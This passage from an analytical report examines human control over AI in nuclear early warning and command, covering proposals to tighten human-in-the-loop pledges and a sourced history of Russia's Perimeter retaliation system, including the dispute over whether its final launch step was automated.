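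The most important difference is the word "informing", by which the three Western governments promised human involvement in producing the information that leaders receive. Biden and Xi promised human involvement only in the decision itself, and Singer thinks they agreed so easily because neither would have considered anything else. The General Assembly, which can't bind states, urged nuclear-armed governments to publish policies putting human control into practice, but Kimball says the major ones have not held sustained talks on how to do so. Washington also removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI after the first draft.

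Lin describes an arrangement that would technically honour a promise to keep a human in the loop and still alarm most people. Software processes the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the president a confident recommendation, with no person involved until then. The president makes the final decision but can base it only on what the software produced. The problem is milder, but still present, when software has a smaller role. It might sort incoming reports and put the one that casts doubt on the alarm at the bottom, or route a message past an official who would have objected. Hays rates both sorting and routing as medium risks.

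Several people have tried to make the promises more specific. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), proposes that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Kimball would have governments physically disconnect AI used for early warning from launch systems, forbid the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, and report regularly to a group of experts.

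Of the conditions Gryazin lists, time is the one that a better interface can't provide. A president with ten minutes can ask perhaps two or three questions about how the software reached its conclusion. Gryazin and Kimball therefore also want governments to move away from prompt launch. Lin notes that giving up vulnerable silo-based missiles would also reduce the risk from a false alarm. Doing so could give a leader hours to decide, compared with the minutes that faster software might give.

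### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

Messmer and Hays hope that leaders will get the time AI saves, but Kimball fears that militaries will use it to speed up operations. His fear has some grounds, since Hays himself describes American programmes for conventional forces that aim to act faster than an opponent can decide. Timed exercises would help to settle the disagreement. Organisers could run the same simulated attacks and false alarms with and without the software, and record when the leader was first alerted, which sensors had confirmed the attack by then and how long the leader took to decide. The results would support Messmer and Hays if leaders had more minutes, with evidence at least as good, and used them to consult or wait, and would support Kimball if commanders simply expected an answer sooner.

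Opinions also differ on whether training can stop officers from deferring to machines. Hays writes that human oversight often collapses under time pressure, and he would also change the system's design, for instance by having displays set out trade-offs instead of a yes-or-no choice. The comparison of West Point cadets with civilians did not settle whether training works. A proper study would randomly select some warning officers to practise with software programmed to make mistakes, then test all the officers without notice months later. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 550 trials with wrong advice in each group to show that training had halved wrong deference from the cadets' 8% to 4%. They would also need to count the correct warnings that officers rejected, because officers who doubted everything would also be dangerous.

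Lin thinks rivals could not verify each other's restraint, because an inspector can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and a cheating government could disguise the code. Gryazin would start with measures that need no inspectors, such as voluntary exchanges of national principles and advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems.

Inspection matters more for some uses of AI than for others. A government has its own reasons to keep unreliable software away from its launch systems, so a rival might believe a promise to do so without inspecting anything. It has far less reason to give up software that finds enemy submarines, and a rival would want proof. Two governments could test inspection in a mock command centre. One team would hide a forbidden link between warning software and launch systems, and another would try to find it without reading secret code.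 If the inspectors usually succeeded, Kimball's physical separation would look enforceable. Limits on submarine-hunting software would remain much harder to check, because the software could run in any large data centre.

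## Russia's Perimeter system and the dispute over automated retaliation

Perimeter is a Soviet-era system that Russia keeps in case an attack kills its leaders. No reliable source shows that it uses machine learning, but it matters to the debate about AI because Soviet officials had to decide in the 1980s whether a machine should give the final order. Some of those involved later gave conflicting accounts of the decision.

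### Why the Soviet Union built it

According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet Union planned from the late 1960s to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The plan's weak point was the order to fire, because the surviving missiles would be useless if an attack killed the leadership and destroyed the main command posts.

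That fear grew in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation". Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee defence official, thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), summarises the interview in which he said this. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, introduced Perimeter in 1986, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019).

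### From activation to launch

Accounts differ in detail, but most describe the same sequence.

1. The leaders activate the system in a crisis. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. To change that, the leaders had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order and allowed a reserve command post to issue one later under certain conditions. Three Russians now have briefcases for sending such permission: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Ryabikhin writes that at least two must send the code.
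2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for the RAND Corporation, lists light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and air pressure as the signs they measure.
3. The reserve post checks whether it has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
4. If it has, duty officers in a deep bunker can launch the command rockets. Hoffman describes the bunkers as hardened concrete globes in a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*.
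5. The rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, bypassing every command post in between.

### Whether a person must act at the end

The fourth step is disputed. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that the system would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, without anyone needing to push a button. He added that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

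Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff designed the automatic trigger. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had described the trigger as real. Hines and colleagues compiled both summaries from notes, so neither gives the men's exact words.

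A Soviet document supports Surikov. In 1985 the Central Committee official Oleg Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would hardly have complained if such a system had been in service. Podvig, who published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), concludes that the automatic mode never operated and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig doesn't know how much freedom the reserve crew had.

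Hoffman and Thompson (2009), who described Perimeter in *Wired* magazine, both say that the last step was left to officers. Barrett says the same, but he relies partly on their work, so his paper is not independent confirmation. Retired colonel Mikhail Timoshenko disagrees, writing that the system made its decisions independently. He also says that Russia took it off duty in 1995, whereas the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that it was still on duty. The evidence therefore favours the view that a human took the last step, at least in Soviet times.

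It is unclear how much protection the officer offers, since he or she would know little except that there had been explosions and that headquarters did not answer. When Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, what he would do in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s gives some reason to hope that crews would recognise a mistaken order. A technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the others recognised the mistake. But these crews had not been cut off from their superiors after an apparent nuclear explosion, and the order was to raise readiness, not to launch.

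Much less is known about the present system. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the Strategic Rocket Forces' main staff, said in November 2018 that Perimeter worked and had been improved, but he did not say how (translated in Russian Defense Policy, *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*). In 2020 Vladimir Putin announced that a command post able to survive a nuclear strike was nearly finished, but he did not connect it with Perimeter (The Moscow Times, *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post*, 2020). Public sources don't establish which sensors Russia uses now, whether the crew can refuse to launch, or whether leaders ever activate the system outside a crisis.

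Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed information that Perimeter's central component uses "artificial intelligence software". Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, cites a Strategic Rocket Forces encyclopaedia that counts knowledge-based systems as AI alongside neural networks. By that definition, the software could be a set of if-then rules written in the 1980s.

### Whether it makes leaders more patient

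Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. A leader who is sure of retaliation, even after his own death, has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov says the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret, even though a secret system can't deter an enemy. Barrett points out that Perimeter's most important audience may have been Soviet generals.

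The command sequence Podvig describes fits this reading. The preliminary command lets leaders respond to an alarm without firing. Podvig thinks that even if the General Staff had believed the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983, it would at most have led to this command, and the leaders would then have waited for explosions that never came. He also doubts the well-known story that Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. No disinterested source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day.

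But Perimeter protects only the launch order, not the missiles. Yesin said that Russia would have few missiles left by the time the system operated. Although he had confidence in Perimeter, he argued in the same interview that if the United States stationed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of striking first.

The Soviet Union may not have planned to wait for an attack to land before launching, either. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov said the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable officials doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond. Podvig disagrees with both and believes retaliation was the strategic forces' only mission.

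Russia's current doctrine leaves open whether it would launch on warning. In 2020 the government listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among its conditions for possible nuclear use, and in 2024 it added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and does not prove that Russia prefers to launch on warning. Still, a government that fully trusted Perimeter would have had less need to announce that it might launch early.

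### How it could start a war

Barrett analyses the opposite danger with a fault tree, a diagram that begins with a disaster and works back to the events that could cause it. Some of these events lead to disaster only in combination, while others are alternatives, any one of which is enough. For Perimeter to cause a mistaken launch, four conditions must all hold:

- Russia has a working system.
- Its leaders have activated the system in a perceived crisis.
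- The system receives false indications of a nuclear attack.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

False indications of an attack would also have to include both an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. A meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb could account for the apparent explosion, and a cyberattack or technical accident could cut communications.

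Meteors are a minor worry. Barrett cites an estimate of about eight asteroid explosions a year worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years. If Russia activated Perimeter for one week every ten years, the chance of such an explosion during that week would average about one in a million per year. Communications would also have to fail, and a meteor produces no radioactivity for the sensors to detect.

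That reassuring figure depends on the events being unrelated. A single nuclear bomb in Moscow could both cause the explosion and cut the communications. Barrett imagines terrorists detonating one bomb near Washington during a crisis and another in the Moscow region two minutes later. The officer in the bunker feels the second blast and finds the lines to headquarters dead. Because the officer does not know that Washington has also been hit, all the available evidence points to an American attack.

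A crisis could also make several of the conditions more likely at once, because that is when leaders would activate Perimeter and when cyberattacks on Russian communications would be most likely. Barrett adds that an officer who knows about American weapons for disabling communications may be quicker to blame a communications failure on an attack. In a conventional war near Russia, NATO aircraft would probably strike command posts, and because of Russian secrecy, NATO planners might not know which ones Perimeter depends on. Even the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time, Yuli Kvitsinsky, said nobody had told him about the system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

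Barrett's fault tree for early warning helps compare the two effects. In quiet times, a mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, officers who pass it to the leaders, and leaders who decide to fire. In a crisis, minor alarms become dangerous too if officers can't resolve them before the leaders have to decide. Perimeter could make the leaders less likely to fire, but it also adds possible causes of a mistaken launch.

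Barrett assigns no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a false alarm reaches the leaders, and that Perimeter lowers the chance that they launch in response from 10% to 5%. Perimeter would then reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by 1 in 20,000, and it would make the crisis safer only if its own chance of causing one were smaller than that. A system that stays off in peacetime and needs a human to launch could plausibly meet this standard. It is harder to show that Perimeter changes what leaders would do, and Yesin's remarks suggest that it may change little.

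### Russian early warning and AI

Russian early warning relied heavily on automation long before modern AI. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Oko satellite network planned a visual channel so that operators could judge the images, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. Software now raises the threat level automatically, though an operator can argue through a separate channel that the warning is wrong. In 1983, the visual picture helped Petrov recognise a false alarm.

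The network has had serious gaps, including in 2014 and 2015, when Russia had few or no working early-warning satellites. Russia has since launched new ones and built new radars. People have also caused false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, which officers cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

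Stefanovich, writing around 2019 for the Russian International Affairs Council, thought AI could help early-warning systems judge an attack's size, source and possible purpose, and prepare a response. He said elements of AI already supported decisions about Russia's strategic forces, but his concrete examples were more modest. In one, researchers built a neural network to predict when missile components would wear out and tested it on air conditioners.

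Baklitskiy believes that a human always remains in Perimeter's decision chain, but that full automation is technically feasible and could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly. He is more worried about officers who keep their formal role but base their judgement entirely on a machine's conclusions. An enemy who tampered with the data could then mislead both the software and the people supervising it.

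Podvig is less sure that AI changes the problem. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he reconstructs how American officers responded to the faulty chip's false missile counts. On 3 June the air defence headquarters gave the all-clear about three minutes after the alarm began, but twenty-one minutes later an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level threat conference. On 6 June the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

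Podvig blames procedures that assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. He concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", and that a command system's design and assumptions matter more than whether it uses AI. The episode supports his point about human involvement, but AI could still make a difference. Officers at headquarters could compare the false numbers with their own sensors. They would have more trouble checking an AI's overall assessment if nobody there knew how the software had produced it, as Podvig himself warns.

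### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

In late July 2025 Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote on social media that each ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, though he also described it as nonexistent. The next day Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions". He did not say where, or whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons. On 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played down the announcement, noting that American submarines were always on duty, and urged caution in nuclear rhetoric.

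Medvedev held none of the three nuclear briefcases, and his post was not evidence that anyone had activated Perimeter. Because the system is secret, he could use it to make a threat and disown the threat in the same sentence. Belyakov's 1985 proposal, by contrast, included notifying the adversary when the leadership activated the automatic system. Trump's reply was also hard to interpret, because the United States keeps its submarines' positions secret.

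The exchange shows how little the other side can learn from such threats. If Russian and American forces had been fighting, officers in Washington would have had to guess whether Perimeter was active before deciding whether to attack Russian communications. The exchange ended without a military confrontation, however, so it doesn't show that such threats lead to escalation.
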